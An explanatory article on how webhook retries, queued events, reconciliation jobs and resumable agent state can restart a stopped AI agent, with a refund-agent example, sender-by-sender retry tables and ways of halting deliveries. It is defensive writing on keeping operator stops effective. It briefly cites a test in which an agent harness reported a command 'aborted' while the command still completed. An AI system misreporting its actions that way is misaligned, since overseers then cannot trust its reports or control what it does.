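# How webhook retries and event backlogs can restart a stopped AI system, and how to prevent it

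## How an undelivered event can restart a stopped system

A webhook is an HTTP request that one service sends to another to report an event. HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to request web pages. For example, a payment company can send a webhook to a shop's server when a customer pays, so the server does not have to check every few seconds. The service that reports the event is the sender, the registered address it sends the request to is the endpoint, and the program that answers there is the receiver.

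Many AI agents start work when a webhook arrives. An agent here is a program in which a language model plans and then acts through tools such as email, a database or a payment account. For example, a customer writes to a help desk, the help desk's software sends a webhook, and the receiver begins an agent run, which is the agent's work from the input that starts it to its end. No person has to be present. Switching off the receiver may only postpone the work, because some senders store the events they could not deliver and try again for hours or days. When a server next answers at that address, the stored events arrive and agent runs begin again, even if nobody decided to restart the agent.

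### From a payment to a retry

Stripe, a payments company, documents each stage. A shop first sets up a subscription, which is a stored instruction for Stripe to send certain kinds of event to a certain endpoint. When a customer's bank later confirms a payment, Stripe creates an event, which is a record of what happened with an ID and a creation time, and sends it to the endpoint in an encrypted HTTP request. Stripe then waits for a response and treats a status code from 200 to 299 as an acknowledgement that the delivery succeeded.

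A delivery counts as failed if the connection never opens, the security certificate is faulty, the receiver redirects to another address or returns an error code in the 400s or 500s, or the response takes too long. Stripe logs the failed attempt and schedules an automatic retry. The account holder can look up when the next retry is due. In live use, retries continue for up to three days.

The gaps between retries grow, usually by a rule known as exponential backoff. *Event and Webhook Delivery Semantics* (Panke, 2026) gives a common version. It is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's standards. The draft has no official standing, but it spells out what most senders leave implicit. Before each retry, the sender waits a random time between zero and a limit. The limit is a base delay multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the number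 of earlier retries, up to a fixed cap. With a base of one second and a cap of 600 seconds, the longest possible wait is one second before the first retry, 16 seconds before the fifth, 512 before the tenth, and 600 before every later one. The growing gaps reduce the load on a struggling server, and the randomness keeps thousands of waiting deliveries from reaching it at the same instant.

Other retry schedules are much sparser. Svix's *webhook delivery guarantees*, a guide from a company that sells webhook-sending software, recommends roughly eight attempts over about 24 hours, an average gap of more than three hours. So a receiver that has been back up for an hour without a delivery may still get a retry later.

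### Why senders keep trying

HTTP does not guarantee that a request arrives. Svix points out that the sender has to build the stored copy of the event, the retries and the stable event ID. Most senders have built these to provide at-least-once delivery, which means they repeat an event until they get an acknowledgement and accept that some events will arrive twice. Despite the name, some events may never arrive, because every sensible retry schedule ends at some point.

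Duplicates come from lost responses. Suppose the receiver handles an event, but the connection drops before its acknowledgement reaches the sender. According to Hook0's *Webhook delivery guarantees*, documentation from another maker of webhook software, the sender cannot know whether the receiver did the work. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals Problem, after two allied armies that can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture, so they can never both be certain of the plan. Exactly-once delivery is impossible for the same reason, so the sender must risk either losing an event or repeating it.

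For most business events, a duplicate notice does less harm than a lost one. If a payment notice is lost, a customer has paid and receives nothing, and the shop may not find out until the customer complains. If the notice arrives twice, the receiver can recognise the event ID and ignore the second copy. Svix's *exactly once delivery* reserves sending once and accepting losses for events such as frequent sensor readings, where the next value replaces the last. Nylas' *handle duplicate webhooks* explains to Nylas customers that the company deliberately sends a second copy of a notification when a receiver fails to respond within 20 seconds. Hook0 lists both Stripe and GitHub as at-least-once senders, but the label fits GitHub badly because GitHub does not retry failed deliveries automatically. A person or script has to request another attempt, called a redelivery.

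This reasoning is sound for lost and repeated events, but it leaves out an event that arrives once, within the sender's normal schedule, after the receiver's owners have decided that nobody should act on it. The usual protection is a duplicate check, which compares each event's ID with a record of those already handled and blocks repeats. It doesn't block this event, because the agent never handled it and its ID isn't in the record.

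### A stop looks like an outage

The example used throughout is a shop with an AI agent that issues refunds and answers support requests. Webhooks from the shop's payment company and its help desk start the agent's runs. On Friday at 18:00 the operators stop the agent, and the receiver goes down with it. On Monday at 09:00 an engineer who has not heard about the stop installs a routine update and restarts every service on the machine, which brings the receiver back up. Friday at 18:00 is the stop time, when the operators declare the system halted. The restart time is when they allow it to work again, which they have not yet done.

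Operators should be able to expect that once the program running an agent has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no request goes to the language model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that run agents and connect them to their tools, gives this standard. Related guarantees can fail even inside one program. In one test, the tester interrupted a 30-second command, and the program immediately reported that it had been "aborted before completion". In all three attempts, the command ran to its end and took effect.

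Webhooks make the standard harder to meet because the events that start new work come from another company's computers, and operators cannot stop them with commands to their own machine. Under Panke's rules, a sender must base its retries only on the outcome it observed and must not infer anything about the receiver beyond what the receiver signalled. A refused connection, a time-out and a failed address lookup all count by default as temporary faults. Both a crashed server and one switched off on purpose can produce these outcomes. The sender therefore treats a deliberate stop as an outage, keeps the events and retries them, which can undo the stop.

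The HTTP status code 410 Gone indicates that an endpoint has closed permanently, and Svix's *webhook retry strategies* calls it the clearest signal to stop retrying. But only a running server can return a status code, so if the operators shut down the receiver completely, it can no longer send this signal.

An agent can restart this way without intending to. The refund agent is off all weekend and does nothing to cause its own restart. Much of the discussion about stopping AI concerns systems that might resist, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, takes that possibility seriously. The refund agent better fits another point in the study, that control over an agent is divided among many actors and a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere.

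The law offers little guidance so far. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system can halt "in a safe state" using a stop button or something similar. It is unclear from this wording whether a halt is safe while a weekend's worth of refund requests waits to be delivered.

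Late events also carry old information. *Updates to webhook retry mechanism*, a notice from the online-shop platform Shopify, explains that a retried webhook contains the original data from when it was triggered, and advises receivers to check the timestamp. Suppose a customer of the example shop asks for a refund on Friday night and a member of staff issues it manually on Saturday. If the help desk's software also resends the original data, the event that arrives on Monday still describes an open request. An agent that acts on the event without checking the order's current state may issue a second refund.

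A sender can sometimes judge that a message is too old to be worth sending. After an outage in April 2026, the monitoring company Datadog replayed most of its delayed notifications, according to its incident report, *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* (2026). It skipped Slack messages and the PagerDuty alerts that call engineers to an emergency, because nobody could usefully act on them any more, but kept webhooks queued for later delivery. Datadog made this choice by channel, and it probably could not have done better, since a sender does not normally know what a given customer's receiver will do with an event.

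### Where the backlog can sit

The backlog is the set of all unhandled events. These events can be at the sender, in queues between the endpoint and the agent, or in the agent program's stored state. Emptying one of these places does not empty the other two.

The sender's backlog consists of the failed deliveries described above, each with a time for its next attempt. This backlog is the easiest for the company running the agent to overlook, because none of it is on the company's own machines.

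Operators put queues between the endpoint and the agent because senders recommend them. Stripe tells developers to return a success code before doing any complicated work, and to process events from a queue at a rate their system can handle. Once Stripe receives this acknowledgement, it has finished with the event and its log shows the event as delivered, although the agent may not have started on it. Panke defines an acknowledgement as a sign of receipt and nothing more. An operator who checks only the sender's log on Friday evening could find no pending deliveries while a hundred refund requests wait in the shop's own queue.

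Such queues also have their own retries. Three Dots Labs' *At-Least-Once Delivery* notes that common queue software, including Kafka, RabbitMQ and Google Pub/Sub, usually guarantees at-least-once delivery too. If a program crashes before confirming that it has finished with a message, the queue may deliver the message again. Killing the agent in the middle of a refund can therefore put that refund back in the queue. Some companies also place an outside relay service between sender and receiver. Panke's draft allows a relay, with the sender's agreement, to acknowledge an event before delivering it, which adds another queue on a different company's machines.

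The last place that can hold unfinished work is the agent program's own stored state. Agents can work on one task for a long time, so agent frameworks save progress and can resume an interrupted run from the last saved point. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems that use one such framework, LangGraph. LangGraph's documentation warns that resuming may run earlier steps again. The study's examples of steps that could be repeated include sending an email and charging a payment.

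It is hard to tell from the outside whether a particular system will resume a run without anyone asking. The sample includes 61 systems that run agents in background tasks, and Mastouri and colleagues say that code and deployment files alone can't show whether a system resumes runs, so evidence from the running system is needed. They focus on reliability, so they count a run that fails to resume as a defect, and one of the 14 guarantees they ask of a deployment is that interrupted runs resume. Developers who follow that advice will build more systems that resume runs without being asked.

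Some designs treat the agent's absence as normal. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes an agent that submits long computing jobs to supercomputers and may then exit. A separate control service watches the job, stores an event when a condition that the agent registered comes true, and has the agent restarted with a summary of what happened. This saves a lot of idle waiting, but it also means that ending the agent's process doesn't stop the agent permanently, because the control service can still have it restarted when a registered condition comes true.

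### The text messages of February 2019

A well-documented case from outside AI shows how long a forgotten queue can last. Syniverse is an American company that passes text messages between mobile networks. *The Secret Life of a Text Message*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, reports that three of the four major US carriers relied on it at the time. On February 14, 2019, one of its servers failed with messages in its queue. Syniverse reactivated the server 266 days later, on November 7, and the queued messages went out overnight to people's phones.

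A Syniverse spokesman first put the number of messages at 168,149 and said the company had sent them "inadvertently" during internal maintenance, according to The New York Times' *Inside the Valentine's Day Text Message Mystery*. Syniverse later said the true figure was higher, without giving it, so the often-repeated 168,000 is a minimum. KPBS's *Got A Weird Text?* reports that one recipient, a woman in Portland, woke at five in the morning to a message from her sister that read only "omg". She feared for her newborn nephew, who was in hospital, and needed three hours to find out nothing was wrong. The law review article notes that the queue could as easily have held evacuation orders or security codes.

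This case differs from the refund agent's in that nobody had stopped the server on purpose, and the messages went to people, most of whom could tell that something was odd. It still matters to anyone who relies on old events expiring, because Syniverse normally deletes a text it cannot deliver after 24 to 72 hours, depending on the carrier, and these messages outlasted that limit by more than eight months. The company did not explain why in its statement. Most likely, the deletion depended on the same server that was down, so the limit could not take effect until the server came back, and by then the messages were already on their way.

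## What each sender keeps, retries and gives up on

Webhook senders hold an undelivered event for a limited time, from a few hours to a few days. The limit normally takes effect even while the receiver is down, because the sender's own machines keep running. Stripe retries for up to three days. GitHub, which hosts software projects, does not retry, but its users can request another attempt within three days, according to *Redelivering webhooks*. Shopify's *Troubleshoot webhooks* puts the limit at eight retries in four hours. The messaging service Telegram keeps messages sent to a bot (an automated account) for at most 24 hours. Svix, which sends webhooks for other companies, retries for a little over 27 hours, according to its *Retry Schedule*.

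| Sender | What counts as failure | Time allowed for a response | Automatic retries | Redelivery on request | After repeated failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | No connection, a certificate fault, a time-out, or any status code in the 300s, 400s or 500s | No published figure | Up to 3 days in live use | 15 days from the Dashboard, 30 days from the command line | Stripe disables the endpoint after "several days" |
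| GitHub | Server down, response too late, or any result other than "OK" | 30 seconds on Enterprise Server | None | 3 days (7 on Enterprise Server) | No disabling rule in its guidance on failures |
| Shopify | Any response outside the 200s, or none in time | 5 seconds | Up to 8 in 4 hours | None described; developers import the missing data themselves | Shopify removes the subscription, with exceptions |
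| Telegram | Any response outside the 200s | No published figure | A "reasonable amount of attempts", within 24 hours | None described | No published rule |
| Svix | Any response outside the 200s, or none in time | 15 seconds | 7 in about 27 hours 35 minutes | At any time, singly or in bulk | Svix disables the endpoint after 5 days, unless the sender has turned this off |

A delivery can fail even if the receiver is running, because it answers too slowly or refuses the request. If the shop's receiver does all its work before answering and takes six seconds, Shopify records a failure and sends the event again, although the agent has already acted on it. If an operator blocks access and the server answers every webhook with 403 Forbidden, Stripe counts each refusal as a failed attempt and keeps the event in its retry cycle.

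### Stripe's retries and redeliveries

In its test environment, called a sandbox, Stripe retries only three times over a few hours. A team that rehearses a weekend stop in a sandbox will probably find no retries pending on Monday, and could wrongly expect the same of the live system.

Someone with access to the account can resend an event from the Dashboard, Stripe's web console, for 15 days after the event is created, or with a command-line tool for 30 days. Automatic retries end on the third day, so a single command can still start an agent run from that event for another 27 days.

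A successful manual redelivery does not cancel the automatic retries. If an engineer resends a notice of a disputed payment on Monday morning to test the receiver, and the agent replies to the customer, Stripe may still deliver the same notice again that afternoon. A duplicate check helps here, provided the receiver recorded the event ID the first time.

Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* describes a quicker way for developers to catch up after their endpoint has been down. They ask Stripe for a list of undelivered events, starting from the last one that arrived safely, and process it with their own script. The list goes back at most 30 days. It includes any event that failed at even one of the account's endpoints, and an account can have up to 16 destinations, including endpoints. An event that the refund agent handled properly on Friday can therefore be on the list because the shop's accounting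 software missed it. Stripe tells developers to guard against processing an event twice, but the reason it gives is that the script may run more than once or overlap with the automatic retries.

This procedure makes sense after a real outage, but after a deliberate stop it gives the agent the whole weekend's work at once, without waiting for any retry. An engineer who hasn't heard about the stop has good reason to run the procedure. Stripe still counts the events as undelivered, so it keeps retrying each one afterwards until the receiver acknowledges it.

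Stripe also does not guarantee that events, including automatic retries, arrive in the order it created them. If a customer opens a dispute on Saturday and withdraws it on Sunday, the agent could receive the withdrawal first.

### GitHub's script

People often assume that GitHub retries failed webhooks as Stripe does, but GitHub's *Handling failed webhook deliveries* confirms that it only records the failure.

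GitHub has made at least one small exception. In early 2026 it added retries for deliveries that hit a particular connection fault inside its own network, which it would previously have dropped. The retries delayed some webhooks by more than two minutes. GitHub treated this as an incident and removed the retries on January 14, according to GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026). The retries weren't for receivers that were down, but they show that GitHub can change its delivery behaviour without the receiver's owner doing anything.

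GitHub does not retry webhooks automatically, so an old delivery can restart an agent only if a person or script with the right access redelivers it. Redelivery requires admin rights for the webhooks of a repository (one project's store of code) and ownership of the organisation for an organisation's webhooks. For a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity and permissions, it requires being the app's owner or a manager appointed by the owner. On Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines, webhooks can be redelivered for seven days instead of three, according to that edition of GitHub's *Redelivering webhooks*.

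Many developers would rather not check by hand, and GitHub gives them a script. GitHub's *About automatically redelivering failed deliveries* provides the code for GitHub Apps, together with a workflow that runs it every six hours, at 40 minutes past the hour, on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated jobs. Each run has the same steps:

1. The script reads a stored variable that holds the time of its last run. If there is none, it goes back 24 hours.
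2. It notes the current time.
3. It fetches every delivery since the last run and groups them by an identifier that stays the same when GitHub redelivers an event.
4. For each group in which no delivery succeeded, it requests one redelivery.
5. It saves the time it noted in step 2, for use at the next run.

The script doesn't limit how many times it retries an event. It records the time before it requests redeliveries, so those redeliveries fall within the period that the next run checks. If they fail, the next run requests them again. An event that failed on Friday evening is therefore sent again every six hours for as long as the receiver is down.

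GitHub lists only the past three days of deliveries, but each failed redelivery is a new entry with a new date, so the script can probably keep retrying one event indefinitely. GitHub does not explain whether the three days count from the original event or from the latest attempt, so anyone who depends on the answer should test it.

The script gives GitHub the automatic retries it lacks, at four a day. The workflow runs on GitHub's machines, so shutting down every server the shop owns does not stop it, and someone reading the agent's own code or settings might not find it. GitHub also suggests running the script on the server that handles the webhooks. Shutting down that server would stop the script, but restarting every service on it would bring back both the receiver and the script that retries deliveries to it.

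Pausing the workflow over the weekend only postpones the problem. The stored variable still holds the time of Friday's last run, so the first run after the workflow is turned back on covers everything since then, as far back as GitHub's list goes. An operator who wants to skip the weekend's events must also move the stored time forward.

According to *Schedule redelivery for a failed webhook event* by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, Akamai retries an event for 24 hours, marks it as failed, keeps it for another seven days and then deletes it. Each requested redelivery restarts this cycle. Akamai sets no limit on the number of requests and notes that, in theory, someone could use them to keep an event forever.

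GitHub's list of deliveries isn't a complete record either. Another GitHub *Incident with Webhooks* (2026) reports that a faulty software rollout on July 14, 2026, caused GitHub to fail to record about 2.4 million deliveries in 20 minutes. About 95% of those webhooks had reached their endpoints. The rest, roughly 120,000, had failed, and nobody could find them in the list or request them again. GitHub traced only 5,463 of the failures to webhooks that had used redelivery in the previous 28 days, which suggests that most GitHub users don't request failed deliveries again. GitHub's *Webhooks delivery degradation* (2025) reports that on December 3, 2025, many records took more than an hour to appear, so an operator who saw no failures in the list during that hour couldn't safely conclude that there were none.

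### Shopify, Telegram and the Svix schedule

Shopify now retries a failed webhook eight times over four hours, with growing gaps between attempts. Older guides give its previous schedule of 19 retries over 48 hours. A receiver that comes back on Monday morning after being down all weekend now has only the early morning's events waiting at Shopify, rather than most of two days' events. Each retry goes to the address the subscription had when the event happened, even if the developer has since changed it.

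Because Shopify retries for only a short period, developers have to recover more missed events themselves. Shopify suggests that after a long outage they fetch the data from the missing period and feed it into the code that processes webhooks. When Elia_Germanetto asked on Shopify's developer forum about retries after an application had crashed (*Webhooks retry after an error*), the replies recommended a regular reconciliation job, which compares the shop's current records with the events the application has handled. One developer runs such a job every 15 to 30 minutes.

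A reconciliation job can restart stopped work without any retry from the sender. If it starts up with the other services on Monday, it finds every refund request since Friday missing from the log of handled events and passes each one to the agent. Shopify's four-hour limit does not prevent this, because the job reads the shop's records instead of the original webhooks. The job's developer decides how far back it looks, which may be two hours or two months. Operators who list the places where events can wait should also list any program that can recreate those events.

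Telegram calls its events updates and stores them for up to 24 hours until the bot receives them. Some may be dropped sooner, because Telegram promises only a "reasonable amount of attempts" and gives no schedule. A bot can receive updates by webhook or by requesting them from Telegram, but not both at the same time. Unusually, Telegram also reports how many updates are awaiting delivery, along with the time and text of the latest delivery error. Operators can read these while the receiver is still off, and a separate option lets them drop the pending updates. When the receiver comes back, Telegram may open up to 40 connections to it at once by default, so a day's messages could arrive almost together.

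Svix makes its first attempt immediately and then waits 5 seconds, 5 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 5 hours, 10 hours and another 10 hours, each counted from the previous failure. Several other companies' webhooks follow the same schedule. Resend, which sends email for software developers, lists it in *Retries and Replays*. Recall.ai, which supplies bots that record meetings, refers customers to Svix in its *FAQs* and uses the schedule for two of its webhook types. An operator may therefore have a backlog that is retried on Svix's schedule without ever having heard of Svix.

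When the retry schedule runs out, Svix marks the message as failed but keeps it. Its web portal has one function that resends every failed message from a chosen date and another that sends messages never attempted at that endpoint, for example because it was disabled at the time. Either could restart the refund agent by delivering the whole weekend's events long after the last automatic retry.

### First deliveries that arrive late

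A retry limit only covers the time after a first attempt has failed. When a sender's own systems fall behind, an event can be hours old before the sender first tries to deliver it. During that time the delivery log contains no failed attempt, and the event later arrives as a first delivery.

GitHub has published several reports of late webhook deliveries. GitHub's *Webhook delivery is delayed* (2026) reports that the average delivery time, normally about 5 seconds, rose to about 160 seconds for an hour and a half in March. GitHub (2023) described the worst of its published cases, on August 15, 2023, when a sustained surge of webhooks overfilled an internal queue and some customers' deliveries came up to 4.5 hours late. GitHub blocked events from the sources of the surge and worked through the rest. Its status page for that day, *Incident with Webhooks* (2023), estimated at 19:24 UTC that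 the backlog would take three hours to clear, and reported it cleared at 21:46. Two weeks later, on August 29, the part of the system that hands jobs to GitHub's workers failed. GitHub kept accepting and recording events that it could not send, and some waited up to an hour.

On June 11, 2026, GitHub moved some of its webhook processing to another region to relieve an overloaded one, and the longer distances slowed delivery. GitHub's *Incident with Webhooks* (2026) reports that the average delay peaked at about 3.4 minutes, but the 99th-percentile delay, which about one delivery in a hundred exceeds, reached 62 minutes. Operators who saw only the average would have badly underestimated how late the last events could arrive. Four days later, a separate fault raised the average delay to about 8.8 minutes, according to GitHub's *Increased latency with webhooks* (2026). GitHub lost no events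 in either incident, so each delayed event eventually reached its endpoint or failed there.

GitHub does not retry failed deliveries, but it can deliver events late. Suppose GitHub events start a coding agent, and its operators stop it at 18:00 on a day like August 15, 2023. They find no failed deliveries in GitHub's list and assume that, because GitHub does not retry, nothing from before the stop is left. They let the agent work again at 20:00. An event from 17:00 could still arrive at 21:30, even though GitHub has not retried it and nobody has requested it.

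Shopify has a four-hour retry period, but it warns developers in general terms that webhooks may arrive up to a day late. Four hours is therefore not a safe upper limit on the age of a Shopify event.

### The refund agent on Monday morning

The shop stopped its agent on Friday at 18:00, and the engineer's restart brings the receiver back 63 hours later, on Monday at 09:00. Suppose the shop receives events from all five senders, that its clocks run on UTC, and that from 09:00 the receiver stays up and acknowledges everything. Leaving aside delays inside the senders' own systems, the published limits give this timetable:

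| Sender | Oldest event that can still arrive | When the waiting events arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | Friday 18:00 | At each event's next retry; for the oldest, by about Monday 18:00 |
| Svix | Sunday 05:25 | Monday, between 09:00 and 19:00 |
| Telegram | Sunday 09:00 | No published schedule; Tuesday 09:00 at the latest |
| Shopify | About Monday 05:00, if the subscription survived | By about Monday 13:00 |
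| GitHub, no script | None | Only if someone requests redelivery |
| GitHub, six-hourly script | Friday 18:00 | Monday 12:40 |

Stripe's 72 hours of retries cover the whole weekend with nine hours to spare. Stripe does not publish the gaps between its retries, so an operator has to look up each event's next attempt in the Dashboard. The GitHub script has the most abrupt effect. Each run requests all of the weekend's failed deliveries again. The most recent run was at 06:40 on Monday, and the next is at 12:40. After more than three and a half hours with no GitHub deliveries, the receiver then gets the whole weekend's backlog in one batch.

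Under the Svix schedule, a retry can arrive hours after the receiver is back up, so a quiet start doesn't mean that no old requests are pending. Suppose the help desk first sends a refund request on Sunday at 12:00. Svix tries at once, again after 5 seconds, and then at about 12:05, 12:35, 14:35 and 19:35. The seventh attempt comes on Monday at 05:35, while the receiver is still down. An engineer who watches the logs from 09:00 until lunch sees no sign of the request. The eighth and last attempt comes at 15:35, and the agent begins work on the refund.

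This is a typical case. Events with at least one attempt left on Monday at 09:00 are those that Svix first sent in the preceding 27 hours 35 minutes. Svix will retry an event before 10:00 only if it first sent it in the 35 minutes before the restart or in one of four separate hours earlier. These windows total 4 hours 35 minutes, about a sixth of the period. If five events are waiting, each equally likely to date from any moment in the period, the chance that none arrives in the first hour is (5/6)⁵, or about 40%. With ten events it is about 16%. On this schedule, Svix may not retry an event until ten hours after the receiver returns, so only watching for longer or checking the sender's own list gives real evidence that no events are waiting.

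Leaving the receiver off for longer does not empty the backlog either. The subscription is still active, so the sender keeps creating events, and each new one gets a full set of retries. If the engineer had restarted the machine on Wednesday, Stripe would have given up on Friday's events but would still have been retrying those from Sunday onwards. The backlog only disappears if the sender stops trying to deliver to that endpoint altogether.

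### When the sender disables the endpoint

Senders eventually stop trying to reach a failing endpoint. Stripe tells account holders that it stops deliveries to an endpoint and disables it after several days of errors or no response. Its public guidance is no more specific than "several days", but its warning emails give exact dates. In a support forum for a WordPress payment plug-in, nomangardazi posted one from 2025. Stripe had tried the endpoint 87 times since May 23 at 00:42 UTC and would stop at the same time on June 1, nine days later. A 2019 email in CiviCRM's *Trouble sending requests to a webhook endpoint* has the same nine-day gap, with 289 attempts since September 12 and deliveries due to end on September 21. Two emails do not establish a rule, and Stripe could change the period, but they suggest that Stripe keeps a failing endpoint active for well over the three days it spends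 retrying any one event.

According to the 2025 email, Stripe may also hold back a shop's new subscription invoices for up to three days when the endpoint cannot receive notice of them. Switching off the receiver can therefore delay the shop's billing, and someone may turn it back on for that reason alone.

Svix disables an endpoint when every attempt has failed for five days. The five days start only after several deliveries have failed within 24 hours, with at least 12 hours between the first and last failure. A brief outage therefore does not start the count, and an endpoint that seldom receives events may stay enabled for much longer. One success ends the run of failures, so the accidental restart on Monday would also keep the endpoint enabled once the receiver acknowledged an event.

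Shopify acts much sooner. According to the forum replies, some apparently from its staff, it deletes a subscription after eight consecutive failures if the developer created it through the Admin API, the interface that programs use to manage a shop. Subscriptions defined in the app's configuration file are exempt. This fits Shopify's official advice that apps with "app-specific" subscriptions need not resubscribe after an outage. One developer in the thread lost the subscriptions of about a dozen stores in a regional outage before anyone noticed.

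The effect of stopping the refund agent depends on the sender. If an order came in soon after 18:00 on Friday, Shopify may have deleted an Admin API subscription by about 22:00 that night, and nothing from Shopify will be waiting on Monday. Svix would disable its endpoint around the following Thursday at the earliest. Stripe, judging by the two emails, would keep trying until the Sunday of the following week. Automatic disabling is therefore not a reliable way to keep an agent stopped over a weekend, because Svix and Stripe, which retry for the longest, don't disable anything until days after the weekend ends.

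After a longer stop, the danger is that new events don't arrive, rather than that old ones flood in. Suppose the shop keeps the agent off for two weeks while it investigates a mistaken refund, fixes the fault and properly approves a restart. The receiver starts and passes its checks, but by now Shopify has deleted its subscription, and Stripe and Svix have disabled their endpoints, so no events arrive. Customers are left waiting for answers, and an operator who has been warned about a flood of old events may well mistake the lack of traffic for a good sign.

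Warnings don't always reach the people who need them. Svix notifies the account of the company that sends the webhooks, which may or may not tell the company that receives them. Shopify emails the contact address on the developer's account but, according to the forum replies, gives no warning for webhooks that a merchant sets up in the shop's own settings. Checking the webhook's status with the sender is safer. Stripe's *The Event Destination object* defines a status field that is either "enabled" or "disabled", and Stripe attempts no deliveries to a disabled destination. Shopify marks removed subscriptions in its delivery logs, and Telegram returns an empty address if a bot has no webhook.

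Some senders turn a disabled endpoint back on without anyone separately deciding to. Hint, which makes software for medical practices, mutes an endpoint for an hour once its last 100 attempts have all failed. According to Hint's *Failed responses*, if the next webhook after that hour succeeds, Hint enables the endpoint again, and if it fails, Hint mutes it for another hour. A receiver that comes back on Monday at 09:00 could have a working subscription again by about 10:00. Sila, a payments company, disables an endpoint after 15 failures in a row, but according to its *Webhook Troubleshooting*, successfully resending a failed event from the developer console enables the endpoint again. An engineer who resends a single old event to test the receiver would therefore switch the whole subscription back on.

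## What each way of stopping leaves queued

Switching off the receiver is one of several ways to stop events from reaching an agent. Operators can also refuse or absorb events at the endpoint, disable the subscription at the sender, or let events pile up in a queue behind the endpoint. On Friday evening all of these methods seem to work, because the agent starts no new runs. They differ in what happens on Monday, when something answers at the address again. For a Stripe endpoint, the differences are:

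| Way of stopping | What Stripe records | What stays queued | What happens on return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down the receiver | Failures | Up to three days of events, at Stripe | Retries start agent runs |
| Block Stripe at the firewall | Failures | The same, plus anything already in the shop's own queue | Retries start agent runs once someone removes the block |
| Answer with an error code | Failures | Up to three days of events, at Stripe | Retries start agent runs |
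| Change the signing secret | Failures, if the receiver rejects bad signatures | Up to three days of events, at Stripe | Retries pass the check once the receiver has the new secret |
| Acknowledge and discard | Successes | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone fetches the events again |
| Acknowledge and store | Successes | Every event, in the shop's own store | Operators decide |
| Disable the endpoint at Stripe | No new attempts | Only events whose next retry falls after re-enabling | Those retries start agent runs |
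| Stop the agent but not the receiver | Successes | Every event, in the shop's own queue | The agent works through the whole queue |

### Refusing deliveries at the endpoint

Blocking Stripe at the firewall leads to retries just as a shutdown does, but the block normally stays in place when an engineer restarts the services on the machine. Stripe sends webhooks from a published list of addresses, so operators can block only those. The receiver behind the firewall and the agent both keep running, so if a hundred refund requests were already in the shop's queue at 18:00, the agent continues to process them. When someone removes the block, perhaps while tidying up old rules the following Wednesday, up to three days of events come in.

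Operators can also make the receiver refuse deliveries by changing the signing secret at Stripe but not on the receiver. Stripe uses this shared string to compute a signature for each delivery, and the receiver checks the signature to confirm that the request came from Stripe. When the secrets don't match, the check fails, the receiver should return an error, and Stripe schedules a retry. Stripe computes a new signature for every attempt, so the waiting events pass the check once someone gives the receiver the new secret.

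Changing the secret may not stop anything at first. Stripe lets the account holder keep the old secret valid for a while and signs each delivery with both secrets during that time. Stripe's setup guide gives the maximum overlap as 24 hours, but its guide to managing endpoints gives seven days. To make the change work as a stop, operators have to expire the old secret immediately.

Whether a wrong secret stops agent runs also depends on the receiver's code. One Ruby example in the setup guide sets the status to 400 when the check fails, but then handles the event anyway and sets the status to 200. A receiver copied from that example would keep starting agent runs even with the wrong secret, and Stripe would count the deliveries as successful. The Ruby example in the guide to managing endpoints does halt when the check fails.

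A running receiver can also answer every webhook with an error code. Stripe retries after any error code, but some senders retry only after certain ones. According to *Connection webhooks error handling* from Zapier, which connects other companies' software, Zapier treats a 429 ("too many requests") or any code in the 500s as a temporary error. It retries for roughly 25 minutes and then drops the event. It treats any other code in the 400s as permanent and drops the event at once. *Webhook Deactivation*, from the contract-management software maker Ironclad, lists only four codes that prevent a retry: 400, 401, 405 and 422.

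| The receiver's answer | Stripe | Svix | Zapier | Ironclad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 401 Unauthorized | Retries | Retries | Drops the event | Drops the event |
| 403 Forbidden | Retries | Retries | Drops the event | Retries |
| 410 Gone | Retries | Disables the endpoint | Drops the event | Disables the webhook |
| 503 Service Unavailable | Retries | Retries | Retries for about 25 minutes | Retries |

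Whether a refused event can still be delivered later therefore depends on the sender. If the shop's receiver returns 401 to everything over the weekend, Stripe still has the recent events on Monday, but Zapier and Ironclad will not send theirs again. A wrong signing secret can lose events in the same way, because receivers commonly answer a bad signature with 400 or 401. Zapier gives a failed signature as its example of a delivery that receivers should refuse permanently.

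A 429 response can include a Retry-After header, an extra line that specifies how many seconds the sender should wait. Zapier follows it for at most ten minutes, so it helps an overloaded receiver but can't hold back a weekend's events.

Operators have to look up these rules for each sender. According to Akamai's *Undelivered events*, the company's retry schedule also depends on the status code, and the first retry comes a few seconds after an error in the 500s. *Event Delivery Semantics* (2026), an Internet-Draft, finds no common contract for retries and acknowledgements. It notes that some senders accept any code in the 200s as an acknowledgement, while others require a specific code or particular text in the response.

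### Which senders obey 410 Gone

A receiver can also answer 410, the code for a permanently closed endpoint, but not every sender obeys it. *Creating Industry-Standard Webhooks with Standard Webhooks* (Wood, 2024) describes Standard Webhooks as an initiative to set common guidelines for webhook development. Svix (2026) treats obeying 410 as a requirement of that standard and disables any endpoint that returns 410.

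Several other companies do much the same:

- Mailchimp, an email marketing service, used to retry three times after a 410, as after any other error. Since April 2021 it has disabled the webhook without a retry, according to Mailchimp's *Returning a 410 from an audience webhook will disable it* (2021).
- Ironclad disables the webhook immediately. Without a 410, it takes at least 100 consecutive failures over at least six days.
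- Smartsheet, which makes online spreadsheets, disables the webhook too. One of its employees confirmed this to sgolux (2023), in *What happens when a webhook callback is responded to with a 410*.
- Keap, which makes customer-management software, marks the endpoint invalid and sends nothing until someone revalidates it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Webhook server error invalidations*.
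- Justt, which handles disputed card payments, doesn't retry after a 410 and recommends the code for permanently ending delivery, according to Justt's *Webhook Retry Mechanism*.

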